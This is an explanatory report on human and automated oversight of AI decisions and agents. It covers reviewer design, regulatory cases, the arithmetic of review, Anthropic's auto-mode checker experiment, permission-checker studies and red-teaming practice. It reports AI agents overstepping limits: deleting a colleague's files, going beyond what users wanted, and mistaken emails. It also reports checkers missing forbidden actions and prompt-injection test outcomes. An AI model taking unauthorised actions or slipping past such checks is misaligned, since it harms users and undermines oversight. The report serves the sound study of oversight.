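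A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the tool. A letting agent may not know how often the app misreads a payslip, and the engineer who knows that may never have let a flat. When no one person can master both, the Dutch authority suggests having people with each kind of knowledge work as a team. An Austrian administrative court ruled in 2023 that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt the algorithm's results uncritically.

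Reviewers can also have the authority to change a decision but seldom use it. Poland's public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into categories, and its advisers could change the result but rarely did. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told staff that the ministry would check corrections and that they would "have to explain themselves". The EU's data protection supervisor also blames heavy workloads, too little training and unclear guidelines, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*.

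The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, adds that reviewers need independence. An insurer could give its claims reviewers full authority to overrule the AI but still let them know that it prefers not to pay out too often.

Making the reviewer responsible, as Anthropic does, gives her a reason to read carefully, and patients already expect a doctor to answer for a diagnosis. But she didn't choose the model, the screen design or her caseload. The Dutch authority warns that reviewers who have to answer for wrong decisions may stop challenging the algorithm. It would be fairer to hold the reviewer responsible for careless work, and the company responsible for mistakes that a careful reviewer could not have caught in the time it gave her.

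### Review that exists only on paper

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for telling drivers too little about it. The case covered events from 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator, CNIL, also worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations.

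Uber disagrees and has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, 2026). Such a policy doesn't prove that anyone carried out the reviews, which is a good reason to follow the ICO's advice and record how a person was involved in each decision.

Having someone look at the case is not enough either. In April 2023, in an earlier dispute about dismissed drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's human involvement had been little more than symbolic. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, similarly says that the reviewer must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the regulator believes that many employers are probably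 relying on solely automated decisions. The ICO's draft guidance also rules out occasional spot checks as a substitute, since they leave the other decisions with no human involvement.

A British firm that can't staff a real review can instead admit that the system decides alone. The law allows this with some restrictions, mainly on sensitive data such as health records, if the firm provides safeguards, including a way to contest the result. Its reviewers can then spend their time on the people who object. This is more honest than a nominal review, but many people with a good case will never object. Firms that build on Claude mostly can't use this option in Anthropic's high-risk areas, because Anthropic's policy requires the review to come first.

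### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that better implementation won't fix the problems with human oversight. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and finds that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Most of the research he reviewed suggests they can't. People follow wrong recommendations, override right ones, and often can't tell the difference.

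Green concludes from this that oversight rules can do harm. A government agency that wants to use a flawed or controversial algorithm can point to the official who checks its results, which makes the system look safe without fixing it. When the algorithm then harms someone, that official tends to get the blame, although the vendor built the tool and senior managers decided to buy it. Green would require agencies to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to approve the plan before the agency could adopt it.

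There is evidence against him, some of which he discusses himself. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score when deciding which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners also had their own information from the call and other records, so the case fits the Dutch authority's advice better than it fits a general faith in human judgement.

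Another reply is that people value review for reasons besides accuracy. A woman who has lost her benefits may want to explain her situation to someone who can act on it, even if an algorithm makes fewer mistakes on average. That is a good argument for letting her speak to an official, but it does little to justify a two-minute review of her file by someone who never meets her.

Green's main point still holds, because these replies show that review can work under certain conditions, while he asks for proof that it works in the case at hand. His remedy is harder to apply to consumer products, since there is no public vote on a landlord's software. But an operator can test its reviewers on realistic cases before launch, and drop or redesign the feature if they can't find the errors. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes a more recent remark of his that reviewers are "on a tight schedule", so the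 test should use the caseload they will have in practice.

### How professionals do with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation and was concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

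These experiments, conducted from 2020 to 2023, used much weaker systems than today's, so the effect may be larger or smaller now. The pattern is still concerning because AI now outperforms people at many more tasks.

A Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women had a much better result (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The trial randomly assigned the women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, AI sorted the scans by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the pairs without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to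 chance. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The radiologists in this trial read the scans themselves rather than just approving the AI's answer, and the AI flagged the scans that most needed a second reader. The trial is therefore good evidence for dividing the work according to what people and AI each do well, but weak evidence for adding a human reviewer at the end of an automated process. It also didn't test the AI alone, so we can't tell from it how much the radiologists contributed.

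Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares an AI system with generalist physicians, each working separately through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials did so 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

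Suppose one of these physicians reviewed the AI's diagnoses on the very hard cases. If she replaced the AI's answer with her own whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%. If she always accepted the AI's answer, accuracy would stay at 83%. She can improve the result only if she can tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. She might be able to, since recognising a wrong diagnosis can be easier than finding the right one, but her own results give little reason to expect it.

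A human reviewer may have information that the AI lacks. In a real clinic, a patient might mention that she stopped taking her tablets last week, or the reviewer might notice that the blood results belong to someone else. Real patients also have preferences about treatment that no test reveals. When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, the reviewer should spend most of their time checking the facts behind the recommendation and looking for anything the AI couldn't know. A landlord, for example, would check that the app had read the right payslip and ask the applicant about a gap in her employment before considering whether the app's ranking was right.

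### The arithmetic of review

A simple calculation shows why a reviewer with a respectable record can still achieve almost nothing. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones, or 30, and let 20 through. Their miss rate, the share of bad cases that a check lets through, is 40%. They also overturn 3% of the 950 correct recommendations (their false alarm rate), which adds 28.5 new errors on average. After review, an average of 48.5 errors remain, compared with 50 before.

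At two minutes a case, the review takes about 33 hours, or about 22 hours of work for each error it removes overall. If 1,000 recommendations arrive every day and each reviewer can review for six hours a day, the company needs six reviewers. At ten minutes a case, it would need 28.

The same reviewers could be very useful or do real damage, depending on how good the AI is:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Right ones overturned | Errors after review |
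|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90 | 60 | 25.5 | 85.5 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 29.4 | 37.4 |

Review reduces errors only while the AI's error rate is higher than *f* / (*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewers catch and *f* is their false alarm rate. Here the threshold is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 4.8%. If a company upgrades to a better model and keeps the same review process, the AI's error rate can fall below the threshold without the company noticing, and review will then add more errors than it removes.

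Some errors often do more harm than others, so a simple count can mislead. If the 30 mistakes that reviewers catch are wrongly refused benefits, and the 28.5 they introduce are payments to people who narrowly fail to qualify, most people would call the review worthwhile. If it is the other way round, the review does more harm than good. A company should therefore count each kind of error separately. It can also direct its reviewers to the results that would hurt someone, which is the effect of Anthropic's exemption for some wholly favourable decisions.

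False alarms are often the easier problem to fix. In the example, reviewers change 58.5 recommendations per 1,000. Having a second reviewer spend ten minutes on each of those would add just under ten hours. If she upheld 90% of the correct changes and reversed two-thirds of the mistaken ones, the total would fall to 32.5 errors per 1,000. The two-minute reviews alone barely reduced errors, but adding the second review would remove about a third of the original errors.

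### Finding out whether reviewers review

The calculation depends on a catch rate and a false alarm rate, and few companies will know either without testing. The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to put cases with deliberate mistakes into the queue and see whether the reviewer objects, which the Dutch authority compares to mystery shopping. These cases should use invented people, and the system must remove them before they take effect. They should also resemble the AI's real mistakes, since a payslip with an absurd salary is easier to spot than a reference the model has subtly misread. To measure the false alarm rate, the company needs cases that experts have already confirmed as right.

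A few planted errors aren't enough to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. A small firm would do better to combine the results of all its reviewers over several months than to rank them on a few cases.

Override rates, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, are much easier to collect. They are most informative when they are near zero. If separate tests show that the AI is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer changes one recommendation in a thousand, she is almost certainly approving without reading. A normal-looking rate is much less informative. The reviewers in the example change 5.85% of recommendations and end up with 48.5 errors. If they changed the same number at random, their override rate would be identical, but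 they would end up with about 103 errors.

Time per case has a similar weakness. A reviewer who approves a 3,000-word file in eight seconds hasn't read it, but a file left open for ten minutes may not have been read either. The app can also record which documents the reviewer opened, which gives a better idea of whether she read the file. Sudden changes in pace, such as a reviewer working twice as fast on Friday afternoons, are also worth investigating.

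The company can also ask reviewers to decide some cases before they see the AI's answer. This limits anchoring, in which the first thing a person sees pulls her later judgement towards it. It also shows what reviewers would decide on their own. If a reviewer disagrees with the AI on 20% of the cases she judges before seeing its answer, but changes only 1% of its recommendations when she sees them from the start, she is probably deferring to it.

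Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's suggestion can improve their review. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's suggestion, including one that asked for their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning alone did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that adopts one should expect complaints from its reviewers. Deciding first also takes longer, which is a reason to use it for a sample of cases or for the decisions with the most at stake.

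Monitoring can discourage reviewers from changing a system's output, as it did in Poland, where changes were recorded and staff feared having to justify them. The tenant-screening app could avoid this by asking landlords for a short reason whether they accept the ranking or change it, so that agreeing takes as much effort as disagreeing. The firm should also be slow to blame individual reviewers. If most of them miss the same planted error, the likely cause is the screen design or the workload, and replacing the reviewers won't help.

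## Getting the user's approval for an AI agent's actions

People who let an AI agent shop, book or send messages for them end up reviewing its actions, usually without training and often while doing something else. The company that makes the agent decides how much checking to leave to them. It can have the agent ask before every step, but users soon approve almost everything. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default in most of its apps instead.

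### Six levels of control

Suppose a man asks an agent to renew his car insurance. The agent has to compare quotes, fill in a form with his details, pay for the new policy and cancel the old one. The company that makes the agent can choose a different control for each step. The table lists the options from strictest to loosest, with examples from three agents that work in a web browser.

| Control | What happens | Example |
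|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent won't take the action, even if the user wants it to | Claude in Chrome doesn't make purchases or empty the trash |
| Hand the step back | The user completes the step herself | Chrome's auto browse has the user finalise a payment |
| Require the user to watch | The agent pauses if the user leaves | ChatGPT agent, when signed in to an email or bank account |
| Ask for approval | The agent prepares the action and waits for a yes | Chrome's auto browse, before it sends a message or submits a form |
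| Let an automated checker decide | A second AI model allows or blocks each action | Claude in Chrome's "Automatically approve" mode |
| Act freely | Nothing checks the action | Claude in Chrome's "Skip all approvals" mode |

OpenAI chose among these controls based on how much harm an action could do and how easily the user could undo it. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a trial of Operator, the forerunner of ChatGPT agent, on 100 everyday tasks with no safeguards. Operator made 13 mistakes, eight of which users could have reversed within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order, and a reminder to take medication set for the wrong date. The reminder shows how a list of risky actions could miss one that looks harmless, such as adding a calendar entry.

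Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers most of the range of approval levels in one product, and shows that the levels can conflict. According to the guide, Claude doesn't pause to ask in "Skip all approvals" mode, but it needs the user's explicit permission in every mode before entering potentially sensitive information into a website. A user who has chosen to skip approvals can't tell from this whether Claude will ask before typing her medical history into a form.

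Companies also enforce some controls more firmly than others. In Chrome, the user must confirm before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, which software identifies by checking each site against a fixed list (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Before a purchase or a message, however, the agent "will try to pause". The list check works the same way every time, but the pause depends on a model identifying the step as sensitive. A company that promises "the agent always asks before buying" should enforce this in software, for example by withholding the user's card details from the agent until the user confirms.

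### What Chrome and ChatGPT agent leave to the user

If the man renewing his insurance used Chrome's auto browse, he would first read a plan and click to start the task. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may then have him pay, accept terms of service and open an account himself. It also aims to ask him before it sends messages, submits forms such as his application, schedules events or changes his data.

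Google tells users, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes and unexpected purchases. The same help page warns that the agent might buy something without permission. Google therefore expects the user to bear the loss even if the agent failed to let the user complete the payment, though a help page can't settle who is legally liable.

Google also describes monitoring as the most important protection. That is reasonable advice for one important task, but subscribers to its AI Ultra plan can start up to 200 tasks a day. Watching them all would take almost 17 hours if each took five minutes.

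ChatGPT agent has the user take over the browser to log in, and OpenAI captures no screenshots while she does so, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page. On some sensitive sites, the agent uses "watch mode", which pauses the task if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. Watch mode can confirm that the user is present, but she may still not be paying attention.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to ask for the user's approval before taking actions that affect the outside world. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The rate was 100% for payments and for changes to document permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. The agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, 89% of the time, compared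 with 98% for a late version of Operator.

These figures don't count unnecessary prompts. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, but its users would soon stop reading the prompts, including the necessary ones. A company should therefore also publish how often its agent asks unnecessarily.

The figures also don't cover what users do when the agent asks for confirmation. OpenAI reported that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. If risk means the number of harmful mistakes, users would have had to catch about 98% of the mistakes it asked about. The best evidence on how many mistakes people catch comes from Anthropic.

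### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked the user for approval before running commands or changing files. In "auto mode", a separate AI model decides whether to allow these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasons for them, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first stage leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through whether to allow it and makes the final decision.

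The checker skips edits inside the user's project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user.

Anthropic compared the checker with people before making it the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

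Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of the commands that the checker blocked, and they stopped only six that it allowed.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
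| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the checker could stop a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person therefore raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points over the checker alone, and it requires asking her about every command.

The testers were also less likely to stop the commands that the checker missed, which is where their help was most needed. They stopped only 5% of these, compared with almost 15% of the commands it blocked. Perhaps the commands it missed looked more harmless to people as well.

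If the checker left the final decision on each suspicious command to users, and they decided as these testers did, they would stop only the 137 commands in the first cell, about 13%. Real users would probably do better, because people pay more attention to a rare prompt with a warning than to the fiftieth routine one. But auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the user gets a run of prompts just when the agent has been attempting things it shouldn't. Stopping the task and explaining why would be safer.

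Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the experiment's design may have exaggerated it. Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a command that would have wiped someone's files. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic doesn't give the checker's false alarm rate in this experiment. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions by its own staff's agents, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4%.

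Most importantly, the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The earlier test also included 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the checker missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

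### What users do outside the experiment

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They are willing to say no, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. A plan describes the task in terms the user understands, and the user sees it before clicking through dozens of other requests.

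People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds, so the difference doesn't show that they are 13 times better at finding dangers in plans. Even so, telling the agent what they want before it starts is a useful form of control, and a far better use of their time than approving a string of commands.

Many users had already stopped approving actions individually. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the approval prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. The strongest practical argument for the automated checker is that it gives these users a check where they had none.

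Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

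This supports the experiment but is weaker evidence, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. If, to use invented numbers, the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result. People who had chosen auto mode before it became the default may also have worked on different projects. Anthropic could address the sampling problem by publishing how often it flags sessions in each mode.

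### When the request is vague

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside stress test of auto mode, found a miss rate of 81.0% on deliberately ambiguous requests.

A later study helps explain why vague requests are hard to check. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. According to the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker allowed it.

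On tasks like this, the checkers missed 54% of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Calling these the checkers' mistakes is somewhat unfair, since a human assistant with the same instructions might have done the same, but the colleague would still have lost the files.

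Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change. For those 132 actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits in place, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Switching to a stronger checking model gave no consistent improvement.

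The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users will forget things, but a consumer agent can ask about important limits before it starts. For example, someone who types "cancel the subscriptions I don't use" may not remember that her mother watches films on one of them. Asking "Does anyone else use these accounts?" would protect the mother better than five separate prompts to confirm a cancellation.

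### Whether a better display helps

If people miss mistakes because approval screens are hard to read, better screens should help. Microsoft Research tested this in three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and shows its user a log of its steps with screenshots. Participants mostly judged its finished answers instead of approving actions in advance, but both tasks involve finding mistakes in the agent's work.

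In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched people use the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

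The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the answer's requirements along with the assumptions the agent had made. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a wrong date.

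For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display with links to the evidence. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one, but the study had so few people that the true difference could be zero. Accuracy hardly changed, at 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

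They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display compared with 3.6 with the old one. One likely reason is that the green check marks came from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that listing and summarising an agent's steps can create an "illusion of accountability".

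An approval screen should therefore take its facts from the website wherever possible. In another study, an agent's log recorded a click on 4 July when the page showed 9 July. A prompt based on the log would have asked the user to approve 4 July, the correct date, when the booking was for 9 July.

### Working out when to ask

That study, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), treats the timing of checks as a mathematical problem of finding the schedule that takes the least time overall. Checking after every step wastes the user's time, but if the user checks only at the end, an early mistake can ruin everything after it.

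They began by watching eight people deal with agents' errors. Most looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from there. The model adds up the time for each of these stages, weighted by how likely the agent is to go wrong at each step.

If every step has the same chance *p* of being right, the probability that the first mistake comes at step *m* after the last check is *p*^(*m*−1) × (1−*p*). The longer the agent runs without a check, the more likely it is to have made a mistake, and the more work it may have to redo. Working backwards from the end of the task, the model calculates the expected time for each possible next check and selects the check with the shortest time.

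The study's shopping task had eight steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent got each one right 87.5% of the time, so it had a 34% chance of finishing without a mistake. If the agent goes wrong at the first step and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. With a check after step four, it has to redo only four steps, which takes 80 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step eight, the check after step four only takes up the user's time.

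In a simulation with 48 people, the model's schedule cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, compared with checking only at the end. It saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the model's schedule.

The model is useful for spacing out checks on work that the agent can redo, such as filling a shopping basket. It is weaker as a guide to safety because it relies on the user recognising a mistake when she checks, which the Anthropic and Microsoft studies give good reason to doubt. It also counts only time, so an email sent to the wrong person counts only as the seconds needed to send another. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. These may eventually be the only checks left, because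 under the model, agents need fewer checks as they improve.

### Whether an automated check is human oversight

Anthropic extended automatic approval to the browser in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*). In late October it began making automatic approval the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan also started in this mode, with a few exceptions (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). Users can switch back to manual approval.

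The argument for the change is that the old prompts provided little oversight in practice. A user who approves 97% of prompts and catches one dangerous command in seven isn't usefully supervising the agent. With auto mode, she still sets the task and can stop it, and Claude tells her when the checker keeps blocking its actions. She may also pay more attention to the few questions that remain, though nobody has tested that yet.

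Critics doubt both the checker and the evidence for it. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* points out that a 17% miss rate lets through about one in six dangerous actions. The software developer Simon Willison wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results that Anthropic published with its experiment (Willison (2026)). The published comparison with human testers also covers only coding. Almost any expert would see that a command that deletes a database is dangerous, but whether a message to an ex-husband is a mistake depends on information that the checker can't access.

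Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. A change in the default that helps the average user can therefore make the most careful users less safe, unless they notice it and switch back.

An automated check is a good safeguard, and on this evidence better than routine prompts, but it isn't human oversight. In the companies' own usage policies, human review means that a person looks at the action before it takes effect. If an agent files a visa application after only an automated check, the user hasn't met OpenAI's requirement of human review for high-stakes actions. A company that uses automated checks should call them that, and use "human review" and "you're in control" only for steps that a person sees. It should also reconsider who is responsible for mistakes.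 Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for what Claude does for her, which is harder to justify when Anthropic's own software approved the action.

### Designing the approvals

The most important rule is to ask for approval rarely, because each unnecessary prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next one without reading it. An automated checker can review routine steps, such as opening pages and comparing prices, instead of the user. Any step it blocks should stay blocked unless the user deliberately overrides it.

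The company should ask for approval only before steps that the user can't easily undo, such as paying, sending, deleting, signing or sharing private information. For the most serious of these, having the user do the step is safer than asking for approval, because typing in an amount takes more attention than clicking "Allow". Software should enforce the pause wherever it can. Claude in Chrome combines the levels sensibly, since it bars purchases and permanent deletions in every mode and lets the checker decide about lesser actions.

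Where possible, an agent should ask the user to approve its plan, including the plan's limits. Anthropic has moved away from this. In the older version of Claude in Chrome, users who chose manual approval saw a plan with a list of websites before Claude started. In the newer version, according to Anthropic's guide, Claude may ask a question or two and then requests approval for each action. Anthropic's own figures suggest that users engage much more with plans than with single actions.

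The man renewing his car insurance would need only three interruptions. First he approves a plan with limits: comprehensive cover, no more than 600 pounds, starting on 1 March, and no cancellation until the new insurer confirms. Then he pays. Finally, the agent asks him about the one remaining step that he can't reverse:

> Cancel your current policy from 1 March? Your new insurer has confirmed cover from 9 March, so you would be uninsured for eight days. You may not be able to restore the old policy.

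The dates in the prompt come from the two insurers' websites, so the user can see that the agent has bought a policy with the wrong start date. A prompt that read only "Allow Claude to click 'Confirm'?" would not have shown the mistake.

Before release, the company can test approval prompts with planted mistakes, as it would test professional reviewers. The test should use ordinary customers and tasks they care about, and place some of the mistakes late in long sessions. If most people approve the cancellation that leaves the eight days without insurance, the company should rewrite the prompt or have the agent refuse to cancel until the dates match.

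## Running a red-team test before release

Testing approval prompts shows whether users notice an agent's mistakes, but the company also has to find out which mistakes and abuses its product allows. To do this, it runs a red-team test, a deliberate attempt to make the product misbehave. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) note in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that by the 1960s the American military was using the term for teams that modelled how the Soviet Union would behave.

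A red-team test is less orderly than an evaluation, but it can find a harm that nobody had thought to measure. An evaluation is a fixed test that gives a score, so it can be used to compare two models on known harms.

### From the policy to a list of harms

Suppose a company is about to release a household assistant that reads its users' email, pays their bills and answers their questions. Testers can start with the company's responsible AI policy, because each promise or rule in it implies a failure to look for.

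| Promise or rule | Failure to look for | Who might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks before it pays | It pays a bill the user hasn't approved | A user who gives a vague instruction, or a swindler who sends a fake invoice |
| The assistant keeps email private | It sends a medical letter to a stranger | An outsider who writes to the user |
| The assistant directs people in crisis to help | It misses signs that a user is suicidal | A user in distress |
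| Customers may not harass anyone | It writes threats to a former partner | A malicious user |

Microsoft's red team works in much the same way. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe its methods in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on more than 80 operations. The team starts from a harm and works back to the ways someone could cause it, because this is more likely to produce findings that matter outside the test. It also considers what people will use the product for. The same model might help one customer write a novel and another summarise patient records, and mistakes in the summaries could do far more damage.

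Many failures happen without an attacker. Microsoft's testers have posed as users who were grieving or talked about harming themselves, to see how a chatbot responded. To check an image generator for gender bias, they asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, generated 50 images for each request and labelled them by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it.

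A list based on the policy will miss any harm that the policy's writers didn't foresee, so the company should leave some sessions open. Open sessions can miss harms too. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined, testers short of time kept returning to a harm that was easy to produce. It makes sense to cover the list first and then give the most experienced testers time to explore. Their findings may call for a new rule, and Microsoft counts red-team operations among the sources of its internal AI policies.

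### The bare model or the finished product

Testing the bare model is efficient, since a weakness there may affect every product built on it. But the household assistant also has an email connection, a payment system, filters and ordinary software. In one Microsoft operation, the testers got into a video-processing product's internal systems through an outdated software component. A test of the model alone would have missed this flaw. Testing only the model can also turn up harmful output that a filter in the product would have stopped.

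The company should therefore finish by testing the whole product with the settings customers will get. Even a test that looks realistic can leave out part of the product. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode. However, both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test didn't cover the safeguards in either company's own browser extension and doesn't show how safe those extensions are.

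Anthropic gave the version number of each product and noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of its checker, which could change the result. A company's tests of its own product can go out of date in the same way. If the household assistant gets a new model the week before release, the earlier tests were run on a different version from the one customers will use.

### Who should do the testing

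The company's own staff know the product and can start testing early, but they may hesitate to recommend stopping a release that their colleagues have worked on for a year. Outside testers are freer to recommend stopping it but usually can't enforce that, as Feffer and colleagues point out. The company can give outside testers more influence by requiring whoever approves the release to answer their findings in writing.

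Some harms need specialists to assess them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI models could reliably spot hate speech in a response but were less reliable judges in fields such as medicine. Models have improved a great deal since that paper came out in January 2025, so a company might now let one grade most of its product's medical answers. It should still have doctors grade a sample to check that the model's grades are accurate.

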